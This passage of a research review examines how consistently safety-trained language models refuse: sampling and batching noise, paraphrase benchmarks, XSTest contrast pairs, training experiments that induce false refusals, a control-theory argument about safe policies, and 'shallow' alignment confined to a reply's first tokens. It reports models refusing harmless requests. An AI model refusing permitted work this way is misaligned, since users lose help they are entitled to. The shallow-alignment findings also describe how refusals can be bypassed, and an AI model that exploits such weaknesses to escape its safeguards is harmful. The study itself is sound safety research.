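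Safety tests usually send each prompt once. Larsen compared single responses from Llama 3.1 8B with the majority label over repeated runs. A single response matched the majority 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, but only 90.3% at temperature 1. With all the temperatures pooled, agreement rose from 92.5% with one response to 95.1% with three and 97.8% with ten. These errors partly cancel out in an average over hundreds of prompts, but they matter more when predicting whether a model will refuse one particular request.

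Larsen tested no base models, so these figures don't show whether safety training made refusals more or less stable under repetition.

### Processing requests in batches

A server that runs a language model for many users often processes several requests together in a batch. The batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, ran all the models at temperature 0 and tested whether this changes refusals more than it changes other answers.

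The first experiment used three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Changing the batch altered 0.51% of labels on safety prompts and 0.14% on capability questions, such as those from exams. On its own, this result suggests that refusals are less stable than answers to capability questions.

Kadadekar's follow-up work removed most of the support for that conclusion. A reviewer read 63 of the apparent changes and found only 17 genuine ones. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as counting two differently worded refusals as a change. This correction lowers the estimated rate to about 0.16%, although it depends on one person's judgement. The gap also disappeared in a larger experiment with 15 models, where safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as capability labels.

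The share of safety labels that changed ranged from 0% to 2.39% across the 15 models. The best predictor of this share was how often a model's output changed at all under batching (a correlation of 0.91). The type of alignment training had no detectable association with the share, though 15 models in four groups are too few to rule one out. The direction of the flips differed between tests. Across the 15 models, 159 flips went from complying to refusing and 81 went the other way, but in a separate test of whether the other requests in a batch matter, 28 of 31 flips went towards complying.

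Kadadekar then reran 55 prompts whose labels had changed before. Of these, 22 changed again with standard serving software, but none did with software that makes the arithmetic independent of batch size. An operator can therefore remove at least some label changes without retraining the model. But rounding errors are so small that they can change the output only when the model is almost evenly balanced between two tokens, and how often that happens may well depend on training.

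### Harmless requests in several wordings

Anonto and colleagues built ParaGuard to find out whether models that refuse one wording of a harmless request accept another. They took 2,000 prompts from three collections of harmless requests that look risky, and generated five variants of each prompt. They made the variants by replacing words, changing the formality, softening or hardening a keyword, or rewriting the whole request.

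Each variant had to pass three automatic checks. Its numerical representation had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 with the original's, where identical sentences score 1. No more than 90% of its characters could overlap with the original's, and a group of classifiers had to give it a middling risk score. This produced about 10,000 prompts. Anonto and colleagues gave them to nine models at temperature 0, inside a fixed safety instruction, and counted a response as a refusal if it contained phrases such as "sorry" or "can't".

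Their Confusion Index is meant to show how badly a refusal contradicts the model's treatment of similar prompts. For each refused prompt *r*, they find the five most similar prompts that the model accepted, *N(r)*, and calculate

$$\mathrm{CI}(r)=\frac15\sum_{a\in N(r)}\left[0.4\,D(a,r)+0.1\,S(a,r)+0.5\,U(a,r)\right].$$

*D* is the average distance between the model's representations of the tokens at matching positions in the two prompts. *S* is the average difference in the probabilities the model gives to those tokens. *U* is the difference in perplexity, a measure of how improbable each prompt is as text, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A model's Confusion Index is the average of CI(*r*) over all the prompts it refused. Its Confusion Rate is the share of refused prompts for which CI(*r*) is at least 0.75.

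| Model | Prompts refused | Confusion Index | Confusion Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.13% |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.1% | 0.748 | 47.92% |
| o3 | 8.15% | 0.743 | 29.70% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 6.29% | 0.754 | 41.30% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.81% | 0.715 | 20.70% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.66% | 0.670 | 0.40% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.65% | 0.737 | 40.88% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.81% | 0.695 | 6.10% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.90% | 0.683 | 2.45% |

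Mistral 7B refused 499 prompts and Qwen 3 8B refused 500, but Mistral's Confusion Rate is about a hundred times as high. Anonto and colleagues take this as evidence that Mistral's refusal boundary is much less stable.

The hundredfold gap depends heavily on the cut-off of 0.75. The two models' average scores are only 0.067 apart, and the cut-off lies just above Mistral's average and well above Qwen's. If the scores follow a bell curve with the reported averages and spreads, a cut-off of 0.75 gives Confusion Rates of about 37% for Mistral and 1% for Qwen, close to the real figures. A cut-off of 0.70 would give about 83% and 19%, so Mistral's rate would be about four times Qwen's.

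A high Confusion Index is also doubtful evidence of inconsistent refusal. The index uses signals from the prompts alone, whereas POSIX tracks the probability of the reply. All three of its components rise as the two prompts become less alike to the model, but refusing one and accepting the other is most clearly inconsistent when the prompts are nearly the same. *D* also compares tokens by position, so adding "please" at the start of one prompt misaligns every later token. The representations and probabilities come from the model under test, so Mistral could score higher than Qwen because it encodes text differently, even if its refusals were equally consistent.

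The paraphrases and the refusal labels add further error. A similarity threshold of 0.60 is loose enough to admit prompts on the same subject with different requests, and the search for accepted neighbours covers the whole set, including variants of other originals. Keyword matching can also misclassify responses. When Röttger and colleagues tested it on GPT-4's responses to safe prompts, it counted 13.2% as refusals, while human readers found 6.4% full refusals and 2% partial ones. It mistakenly counted a reply about disposing of a dead hamster, which began by saying sorry for the loss. For models that refuse about 5% of prompts, errors of this size could be as large as the refusal rate.

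The two Llama 2 models had refusal rates of 59.1% and 62.2%, too far above the other seven models' rates for such errors to explain the gap. The Confusion Rates are much weaker evidence. The share of original prompts whose variants drew both refusals and answers would be a more direct measure. Since Anonto and colleagues tested no base models, ParaGuard can't show whether safety training caused the differences in consistency.

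Similar tests are harder to run with harmful requests, because a safety-trained model asked to paraphrase them may refuse or change their meaning. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) prepared 370 harmful requests under five conditions, using methods without a safety filter, such as machine translation, where possible. It fixed each text in advance so that every model received the same words.

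### Edits that change what the user is asking for

A model that refuses everything would pass any test made only of paraphrases but fail on contrast pairs such as those in XSTest, where a small edit should change whether the model refuses. Röttger and colleagues wrote 25 safe prompts for each of ten categories in XSTest, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, video games and historical events. At least two people labelled each response.

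The table shows the percentages of safe and of unsafe prompts that each model fully refused in 2023. The last column is the percentage for unsafe prompts minus the percentage for safe ones. It would be 0 for a model that refused everything or nothing, and 100 for one that refused every unsafe prompt and no safe ones.

| Model | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused | Difference (points) |
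|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B chat, original system prompt | 38% | 99.5% | 61.5 |
| Llama 2 70B chat, no system prompt | 14% | 97.5% | 83.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.8% | 23.5% | 22.7 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 87.5% | 77.9 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 97.5% | 91.1 |

Mistral 7B almost never refused a safe prompt, but it answered most of the unsafe ones. Llama 2's mistakes were hard to anticipate. For example, without its system prompt, it explained how to build a weapon in Minecraft but refused to help a user beat their partner at checkers.

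Röttger and colleagues attribute such mistakes to "lexical overfitting", where a model reacts to words like "kill" regardless of the rest of the sentence. They suspected that these words had appeared mostly in harmful requests during Llama 2's safety training, but couldn't check because Meta had not published the data.

Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, looked for the refusal boundary inside models. They recorded each model's internal state at the end of a prompt and projected it onto two dimensions. Harmful prompts and ordinary harmless ones formed separate clusters, and harmless prompts of a kind that models often refuse tended to lie near the border between them. The researchers used this pattern to pick 8,400 prompts in seven languages for MORBench, a new test of false refusals. But they examined only finished models. A harmless prompt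 with alarming words might fall between the clusters in a base model too, so the pattern doesn't show that safety training put the boundary there.

### Changing only the safety training

The results above all come from comparing finished models, so they can't show whether safety training is the cause. Three studies from 2026 do isolate some effect of safety training. Two compare a model before and after refusal training, and the third trains copies of a base model on different refusals to the same requests.

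Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested an idea close to Röttger and colleagues' suspicion. They took a version of Llama 3 8B that its developer had modified to refuse very little, and trained it to refuse a set of harmful requests. They then tested it on harmless versions of those requests, which GPT-4o made by removing the harmful content and keeping the rest. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about getting documents out of a filing cabinet "legally and securely". GPT-4o also reworded each harmless version three times, moving further from the original each time.

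The table shows how often the model refused these harmless prompts. In the last column, training also included harmless requests with helpful answers, which carried 80% of the weight.

| Test prompts | Before training | Trained on refusals only | Trained on refusals and helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless version | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Close rewording | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Looser rewording | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
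| Loosest rewording | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The training caused these false refusals, since the same model refused almost none of the prompts before it. The model refused prompts less often the further they were from the training data.

These averages also put bounds on how consistently the model treated rewordings. Before training, it refused so few of the harmless versions and their loosest rewordings that it can have treated at most about 6% of the pairs differently. After training on the mixture, the two refusal rates were at least 26 percentage points apart, so it must have treated at least 26% of the pairs differently. Mixed training therefore made the model less consistent across these rewordings. Training on refusals only made it consistent but unhelpful, since it refused nearly everything and can have treated at most about 4% of the pairs differently.

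Llama 2's chat model, which had already been through safety training, also became less consistent when Xue and colleagues gave it a variant of the same refusal training. Before this training, it treated at most 25% of prompts differently from their loosest rewordings. Afterwards, the share was at least 35% with mixed training and at least 33% with training on refusals only. The loosest rewordings drop some details of the request, so they are not strict paraphrases, but a good model would answer all of them. For close rewordings, the averages are too similar to show whether consistency changed.

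This training was much cruder than what large developers do. In one test, the retrained Llama 3 refused 96% of grade-school maths problems, even though its training had included about 22,000 general instructions with helpful answers. When Xue and colleagues replaced those with 248 harmless examples based on the harmful requests, it refused only 1% of the maths problems. But it also complied with 8% of the harmful requests in one benchmark, up from 1.4%. The choice of harmless examples therefore affected false refusals far more than their number did.

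In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. The version they highlight refused 84.8% of such requests, up from 9.5% before training, and its rate of unsafe responses on three general benchmarks fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. But it also refused 74% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 2%. Few of those prompts concern politics, so the refusals spread well beyond the subject of the training.

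They then tested whether better data could make the boundary more precise, using 1,539 held-out pairs of a manipulative request and a harmless one on the same subject. After training on refusals only, the model refused 91.9% of the manipulative requests and 32.9% of the harmless ones. With about 5,000 harmless counterparts added to the training data, it refused 87.7% and 4.2%. These averages imply that the model refused the manipulative request but not the harmless one in at most 67% of pairs without the added data, and in at least 84% with it. The added data made the model more sensitive to meaning, although the model missed a few more of the manipulative requests. The result comes from one topic and one training run of each kind.

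Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, started from base models, which rules out any influence from earlier safety training. They trained copies of each model on the same 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, varying only the form of the refusals. Some copies learned from a stock phrase such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", followed by reasons. Others learned from the stock phrase alone or the reasons alone. In a further version, the reasons explicitly named the act the user asked about. The safe prompts below come from XSTest, and the harmful ones from another benchmark, MaliciousInstruct.

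| Refusals in the training data | Llama 3.1 8B: safe prompts answered | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful prompts answered | Mistral 7B: safe prompts answered | Mistral 7B: harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase, then reasons | 39% | 2% | 49% | 0% |
| Stock phrase only | 48% | 2% | 56% | 1% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 6% | 75% | 6% |
| Reasons that name the act | 80% | 5% | 83% | 8% |

After training with the stock phrase and reasons, Llama refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. After training with reasons only, it explained how to blow up a balloon but still refused to help blow up a house. Kim and Kim argue that because a stock phrase is the same for every harmful request, the model learns to connect it with surface features such as the words "blow up". Reasons vary with the request, so in their view they teach the model more about what makes a request harmful.

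Because the requests were the same in every condition, the form of the refusals must have caused the differences. With Llama, changing only the form doubled the share of safe prompts that the model answered, though it also answered a few more harmful ones. All the conditions involved some kind of safety training, so the results don't show how any of them compares with having none.

These three experiments show that refusal training can make a model less predictable near the boundary, and that the extent depends largely on the harmless examples and the form of the refusals. None of them rewarded the model for treating two wordings alike, which is what consistency training does.

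### Rewording other tests of alignment

Wording may also affect tests for unwanted behaviour other than complying with harmful requests. In *ManagerBench* (2025), which tests how models trade off safety against operational goals, researchers used GPT-4o to paraphrase the goals, then retested one model from each of four families. The harm-related score changed by 5 points for a Gemini model, and by less than 0.2 points for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. These scores are averages, so changes in individual answers could have cancelled out.

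A small experiment in July 2026 compared rewording with repetition in 14 models of widely varying ability. It covered honesty, attempts to persuade people of harmful things, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each test used only two or three original prompts. The experimenters ran each original prompt 20 times and each of 26 variations four times. The variations ranged from typing errors to changes of tone.

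In the sycophancy test, rewording changed almost every model's score by more than repetition did. The same was true of most models in the other two tests, but less clearly. The direction of the change varied between models and tests, and more capable models were not steadier overall. Presenting a situation as hypothetical made models more sycophantic, and this was the only consistent effect. It was smaller in more capable models, though a few weak Llama models account for much of that trend.

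## A control problem in which safety makes the right action more sensitive to the task

Xue and colleagues found that refusal training can make a model treat similar harmless requests differently. Better training might fix that, but part of the cause may be that the right action changes more between similar tasks when it also has to be safe. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) investigates this possibility for AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions. Agents can often do an unfamiliar task but fail to do it safely. The researchers prove a theorem about a much simpler agent, a controller for a physical system, then test in experiments whether other agents, including a small language model, show the same pattern.

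### The system, the task and the safety requirement

Take a heating and cooling unit that keeps a room near a set temperature. Let *x<sub>t</sub>* be the room's deviation from that temperature at hour *t*, *u<sub>t</sub>* the heating or cooling that the controller applies, and *w<sub>t</sub>* a disturbance, such as someone opening a window. In larger systems each of these is a list of numbers, and they follow the rule

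$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+Dw_t.$$

The matrix *A* determines how much of a deviation remains if the controller does nothing, *B* how strongly its actions work, and *D* how disturbances enter. The controller tries to keep down the total cost

$$\sum_t \left(x_t^\top Q x_t+u_t^\top R u_t\right),$$

where *Q* sets how much deviations matter and *R* how expensive actions are. The researchers keep *R* fixed and let *Q* specify the task. Two tasks are similar if their matrices are close together, so this setting has the clear measure of distance that prompts lack.

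Both of the controllers they compare multiply the current state by a matrix *K*, so that *u* = *Kx*. The ordinary controller uses the *K* that minimises the expected cost when disturbances are random. The safe one prepares for the worst. Starting from zero deviation, it minimises

$$\max_{w}\;\frac{\sum_t \left(x_t^\top Q x_t+u_t^\top R u_t\right)}{\sum_t \|w_t\|^2},$$

the most cost that an opponent could cause per unit of disturbance. Engineers call this H-infinity robustness, after a norm that Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *H^infinity control theory* defines as the largest output a system can produce from an input of size at most one.

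### An example with one number

Suppose that 10% of a deviation remains after an hour without heating or cooling, so *A* is 0.1, and that *B*, *D* and *R* all equal 1. The task is then a single number *q* between 0 and 1, which says how much the user minds deviations. Solving both problems gives the share of the remaining deviation that each controller cancels:

| *q* | Ordinary controller | Safe controller |
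|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3% | 33% |
| 0.06 | 6% | 67% |
| 0.09 | 8% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 33% | 100% |
| 1.00 | 50% | 100% |

The safe controller reacts more because the worst disturbance pushes the same way every hour, so deviations build up. If a share *c* of each deviation carries over to the next hour, the squared deviations grow in proportion to 1/(1 − *c*)², and cutting *c* from 0.1 to 0 reduces them by 19%. Random disturbances partly cancel out, so the squared deviations grow only in proportion to 1/(1 − *c*²), and the same cut reduces them by 1%. Correcting deviations is therefore much more worthwhile for the safe controller, even when the user minds them only slightly.

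The safe controller's *K* changes by at most 1.11 per unit of *q*, and the ordinary controller's by at most 0.10. These maximum rates are their Lipschitz constants, and the safe one is 11 times as large. For any one-dimensional system in which a share *a* of a deviation remains, with *a* between 0 and 1, the ratio of the two constants is 1 + 1/*a*.

This ratio grows without limit as *a* approaches zero because the ordinary controller almost stops responding to the task. With the other numbers set to 1, its slope falls towards 0, while the safe controller's slope falls only towards 1.

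The Lipschitz constant also describes only the steepest part of a function. Above *q* = 0.09, the safe controller takes the same action for every task, while the ordinary controller's action still varies from task to task. Someone who knew only that *q* was between 0.1 and 1 could predict the safe controller's action exactly, but not the ordinary one's.

### The theorem and its proof

For systems with more dimensions, the researchers prove that

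$$\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}})\;\ge\;\frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|\left(2+4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|\right)}\;\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{ordinary}}).$$

Here ‖*A*‖ is the largest factor by which *A* can stretch a vector, and the other matrix norms are defined the same way. α lies between 0 and 1. It equals 1 if deviations last longest in the same direction in which actions have the strongest effect and the smallest penalty, and it is smaller if these directions differ.

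The theorem has three conditions:

- The system must settle quickly without help. The exact limit on ‖*A*‖ is 1/(1 + √2 + √2‖*B*‖²‖*R*<sup>−1</sup>‖), which is always below 0.42.
- *A*, *B* and *D* must be symmetric, and they and *R* must give the same product in whichever order one multiplies them. This allows the problem to split into separate one-dimensional problems.
- In a direction that attains α, some of a deviation must carry over from one step to the next, and disturbances must have some effect.

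Even under these conditions, the theorem guarantees that the safe controller is steeper only when the fraction in the formula is greater than one. In the heating example the fraction is 1.67, below the true ratio of 11. If 20% of a deviation remained instead of 10%, the fraction would be 0.83 and the theorem would no longer guarantee that the safe controller is steeper, even though the true ratio would be 6.

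The proof bounds the ordinary controller's Lipschitz constant from above and the safe controller's from below. The ordinary controller's *K* depends on a matrix *P* that solves an equation of the form *P* = *T<sub>Q</sub>*(*P*). The researchers show that applying *T<sub>Q</sub>* to any two candidate matrices reduces the distance between them by more than half. A small change in *Q* therefore moves the solution by at most twice as much, which limits how fast *K* can change.

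They need to find only one place where the safe controller is steep, because a Lipschitz constant is a maximum. They split the system into one-dimensional problems and show that its worst-case cost is the largest of the worst-case costs of those problems. Then they choose a task for which one direction has the largest cost. In that direction the safe controller has to use the one-dimensional solution, so the slope of that solution is a lower bound on the controller's Lipschitz constant.

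The researchers also estimated both Lipschitz constants for random systems with four and eight dimensions by comparing the controllers for thousands of tasks. The safe controller's constant was consistently larger, even in systems that didn't meet the theorem's conditions.

### Why a steeper rule could be harder to learn

Suppose a learner knows the right action for one task and must guess it for another at distance δ. If the correct rule has Lipschitz constant *L*, the two right actions can differ by up to *L*δ. To get the same bound for a rule that is 11 times as steep, the learner needs examples 11 times as close together. If it takes *d* numbers to describe a task, that could mean 11<sup>*d*</sup> times as many examples.

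This is a worst case, and a steep rule can still be simple. The safe rule in the heating example is a straight line followed by a flat stretch, so a learner given this shape could fit the rule from a few examples. The researchers acknowledge that the Lipschitz constant is only a stand-in for how hard it is to generalise.

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, seem biased towards rules that respond little to small edits. A function's sensitivity at a given input is the number of symbols that would each change the output if altered alone. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) proves that, on long inputs, a transformer can fit a sensitive function only with weights so finely balanced that a slight change to them spoils the fit. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) considers functions that are sensitive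 at every input, such as reporting the first symbol of a string. For long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights has zero probability of computing such a function, and the theory predicts that training will effectively never find one either.

Refusal is a less extreme case, because for most prompts no single-word change should turn a refusal into an answer. The exceptions are near the refusal boundary, as in XSTest's contrast pairs. These results suggest that transformers tend to learn smooth rules, but they don't suggest that transformers can't learn to refuse correctly. If this tendency does affect safety training, the model will probably err by refusing both prompts in a pair or answering both. But *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* cautions that its theorems alone have no implications for real-world generalisation.

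### Students that imitate safe and ordinary teachers

The researchers tested the idea on trained agents by having "student" networks imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. They then measured how far the students departed from their teachers, both on new examples of the training tasks and on tasks the students had never seen.

| Setting | Familiar tasks: safe | Familiar tasks: ordinary | New tasks: safe | New tasks: ordinary |
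|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system, 10 dimensions | 0.02% | 0.01% | 40% | 0.3% |
| Drone avoiding forbidden zones | 0.006% | 0.003% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Drone withstanding gusts | 0.007% | 0.003% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| Language model editing customer records | 16.5% | 15.8% | 25.9% | 16.9% |

For the linear system and the drone, the figures are squared errors as a percentage of the squared size of the teacher's action. For the language model, they are the percentage of actions that didn't match the teacher's.

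The student models for the linear system were trained on 800 tasks. In another version, the researchers trained a network on the exact controllers for 64,000 tasks. Its error on new tasks was still 13% for the safe controller, compared with 0.1% for the ordinary one, so more data of this kind would not easily close the gap.

The simulated drone had to fly to a target. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes on the way, and another had trained against gusts with a force of up to a fifth of the drone's weight. The students learned from flights to 30 targets and were tested on 10 others.

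In the language model experiment, a student model, Llama 3.2 1B, was trained to imitate a teacher, GPT-5.2, in creating and updating records in customer-management software. The safe teacher followed seven rules, such as warning the user before saving personal data or before entering a phone number that didn't have exactly ten digits. The student saw the teacher's actions but not the rules. It trained on 24 kinds of task, and the researchers tested it on six others.

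The phone number rule is very abrupt, since deleting one digit changes the right action from typing the number to giving a warning. Yet on familiar tasks with new names, numbers and other details, the safe student made only slightly more errors than the ordinary one. This suggests that the safe student could learn sharp rules for familiar tasks but had trouble applying them to new kinds of task.

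The language model result is weaker evidence for the theory than the other two. Any difference in an action's text counted as an error, so a correct warning in different words was marked wrong. The safe teacher's rules made its runs longer, and the extra steps made up about 12% of the total. Differently worded warnings could therefore account for much of the nine-point rise in the student's errors. The experiment also didn't measure how steep either teacher's behaviour was. The safe student had more rules to learn, and that alone might explain its difficulties.

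All the students learned by imitation, and safety may carry over better with other training methods. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* describes MOSAIC, which uses reinforcement learning on pairwise comparisons of action sequences to train language model agents to plan, check the plan for safety, and then act or refuse. On benchmarks unlike its training data, MOSAIC reduced the agents' harmful behaviour by up to 50% without making them worse at harmless tasks. Training can therefore make behaviour safer on new tasks, but this result doesn't show that safety carries over as easily as the ability to do the tasks.

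### When a safe rule has to jump

The theorem is about withstanding disturbances, but refusing a harmful request is more like staying out of a forbidden area. Robotics has a stronger result for that kind of safety. *Topological complexity of motion planning* considers rules that choose a robot's route from its starting point and destination. It proves that the route can always change continuously with both points only if the space of permitted positions is contractible, meaning that one can shrink it smoothly to a point without leaving it.

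On an open floor, which is contractible, the robot can always drive straight to its destination. A pillar in the middle makes the floor non-contractible. If the destination moves slowly round the pillar and back to where it began, the robot's route has to jump at some point, for example from passing the pillar on the left to passing it on the right. Otherwise the route would end up with an extra turn round the pillar, even though the destination was the same as at the start. *Configuration Spaces and Robot Motion Planning Algorithms* (2017) gives the example of a robot on a circular track. If the robot takes the shorter way round, its route reverses as the destination passes the point directly opposite the robot. Any other rule for choosing the route also has a jump somewhere.

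So forbidding a region can turn a smooth rule into one that has to jump, however good the training, but it doesn't always. In the drone experiment, all the targets were at the same height, above the cubes, so the drone could have climbed by a fixed safe path and then flown straight across. Its route would then have changed smoothly with the target.

Behaviour that follows a rule with a jump can still be easy to predict. Anyone who knows that the robot takes the shorter way round can predict its route to almost every destination, and anyone who knows the ten-digit rule can predict when a warning will appear. Jumps that follow no learnable rule are harder for users to predict.

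Two paraphrases of a request specify the same task, so an ideal safe rule would treat them alike, however sharply its actions changed between different tasks. A model that answers one paraphrase and refuses the other is therefore still making a mistake. The theorem compares two ideal controllers rather than one model before and after training, so it can't show that safety training makes language models more abrupt. But it does give a reason not to judge that training by smoothness alone. Adversarial training can smooth a model's behaviour in every direction, which might make the model fail to respond to a missing digit in a phone number, much as Tramèr and colleagues' classifier did with changes to handwritten digits.

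## Safety training that changes mainly the first words of a reply

A language model writes a refusal one token at a time, predicting each token from the prompt and the reply so far. The first word of a reply therefore becomes part of the input for everything after it. Suppose a model replies twice to the same request and happens to begin with "I" the first time and "To" the second. It then continues from two nearby inputs that differ by one word. If it refuses in one case and complies in the other, the random choice of first word determined whether it refused.

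How much this matters depends on whether the model can still refuse after a different start. Let *p* be the probability that a reply opens with a refusal, and *r* the probability that the model refuses anyway after opening in some other way. If replies that open with a refusal always go on to refuse, the overall refusal rate is *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. With invented numbers, suppose *p* is 95% for one wording of a harmful request and 60% for another:

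| Chance of refusing after another opening (*r*) | Wording 1 refused | Wording 2 refused | Replies to the two wordings disagree | Two replies to wording 2 disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 60% | 41% | 48% |
| 90% | 99.5% | 96% | 4% | 8% |

If a model recovers from a bad opening with probability *r*, the effect of any change in the opening is multiplied by 1 − *r*. A model that recovers 90% of the time is a tenth as sensitive to changes in its first word, whether from random sampling or rewording, as one that never recovers.

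Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training has changed models' probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of a reply, just enough to start a refusal. They call this shallow safety alignment, and argue that it leaves models poor at recovering when a reply starts without a refusal.

### What a refusal phrase does to a base model

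Qi and colleagues gave 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 96.1% of its replies opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Google's Gemma 7B chat model opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. They then took the base versions of both models and started their replies with a refusal phrase. GPT-4 judged how many of the finished replies were harmful:

| Start of the reply | Llama 2 base: harmful | Gemma base: harmful |
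|---|---|---|
| Nothing supplied | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

When given the first five words of a refusal, the base models were about as safe as their chat versions, which gave harmful replies to 0% and 2.1% of the requests without being given those words. Base models learn from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing usually continue to refuse. A developer could therefore make a model look safe by changing only the first few tokens of its replies, but this experiment doesn't show that Meta's and Google's training works that way.

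For that, Qi and colleagues compared the probabilities of each chat model with those of its base model. They took a harmful answer to each of the 330 requests, written by a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had lost its safeguards. At each position *t* in an answer *y*, they calculated

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot\,|\,x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\,|\,x,y_{<t})\right),$$

where *y*<sub><*t*</sub> is the part of the answer before that position. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on, in both model families. In other words, once some harmful text was in place, the chat model's predictions were much closer to those of the model that had never learned to refuse.

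*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 later. By a standard inequality, a divergence of 0.5 still means that the total probability of some set of next tokens can differ by up to 50 percentage points between the two models. "Shallow" therefore means that training changes later tokens less than early ones, though it still changes them.

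### Why the later words change less

Qi and colleagues suggest why each kind of training changes mainly the first words of a reply. People don't naturally write example replies that start to help with a crime and then refuse, so supervised fine-tuning doesn't train the model to refuse after a harmful opening. In RLHF, the model is trained on replies it generates itself, which are scored with rewards. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever generates a harmful opening, so training almost never penalizes the text that would follow one.

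The formula for the best possible RLHF model suggests another reason. It reweights whole replies by their reward, and working out what this implies for a single token gives

$$\pi^*(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t})=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t})\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,|\,x,y_{\le t}\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,|\,x,y_{<t}\right]}.$$

Here *r(x, y)* is the reward for the reply, and each expectation averages over the ways the reference model might finish it. Only the numerator includes the new token. If the first few tokens already determine the reward, later tokens can't change either average, so the fraction is 1 and even a perfectly trained model keeps the reference model's probabilities for the rest of the reply.

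*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) proves a matching result about the training process. Let *h<sub>t</sub>* be a reply's expected harm given its first *t* tokens. The training signal at position *t* is the covariance between *h<sub>t</sub>* and the change in the weights that would make the chosen token more likely. If harm depends only on the first *k* tokens, *h<sub>t</sub>* stops changing after them, and the signal from every later position is zero. Young calls *k* the harm horizon and concludes that more data or better optimisation can't deepen alignment without changing the objective.

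That conclusion depends on its condition. A reply that begins to explain something dangerous and then breaks off does less harm than one that finishes, so a sensible reward would still depend on the later tokens. By the formula above, the best model would then change those tokens too. The condition could still nearly hold if a model never turns back from a harmful opening, because the opening would then settle how harmful the reply will be. In that case, the lack of practice that Qi and colleagues describe may be the underlying problem, and examples of turning back could fix it.

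Neither argument explains why supervised training on complete refusals, often hundreds of tokens long, has so little effect on later tokens. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) traces this to "autoregressive consistency", a property that base models already have. Once a reply is under way, a model with this property predicts how it continues with near certainty. Formally, a base model is autoregressively consistent on a set of replies if, for any ε > 0, it gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε beyond some position in each reply.

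In supervised training, a token the model already expects produces only a small gradient. The gradient on the correct token's score has size 1 − *P*, where *P* is the model's probability for that token. If a base model gives the "I" of "I cannot" a probability of 2%, the gradient is 0.98. If it then gives a later word of the refusal 99%, the gradient is 0.01. Lyu and colleagues prove that, under their assumption, late positions contribute little to the gradient at the start of training, both in supervised fine-tuning and in DPO. They then show by induction that each small update leaves the late positions nearly as predictable as before, so the next update is also concentrated on the early positions.

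Lyu and colleagues also measured how closely real models fit the assumption, using 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In both Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the actual next token rose steeply over the first few positions on both kinds of reply, then levelled off at around 0.5 rather than near 1. They reasonably point out that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many different words could come next, and call the result a soft version of their assumption.

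At a probability of 0.5, the push is still half its maximum, and the bound in the proof is too loose to rule anything out. The mechanism could still apply, because an average of 0.5 may include many near-certain tokens and a few open choices. The theorem also requires a learning rate low enough to limit how far the weights can move over all of training, and that limit alone keeps late positions near the base model. The theory gives a good reason to expect training to change the model's predictions of later tokens less, but it doesn't show that they stay the same, which is consistent with the remaining divergence that Bach and colleagues measured.

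The training data may add to the effect. Qi, Qiu and colleagues found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the differences between preferred and rejected replies are often concentrated in the early tokens. Bach and colleagues propose that early tokens also receive stronger gradients because every later prediction depends on them. This gradient effect would apply to any fine-tuning, so it can't explain anything specific to safety training.

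### Teaching a model to turn back

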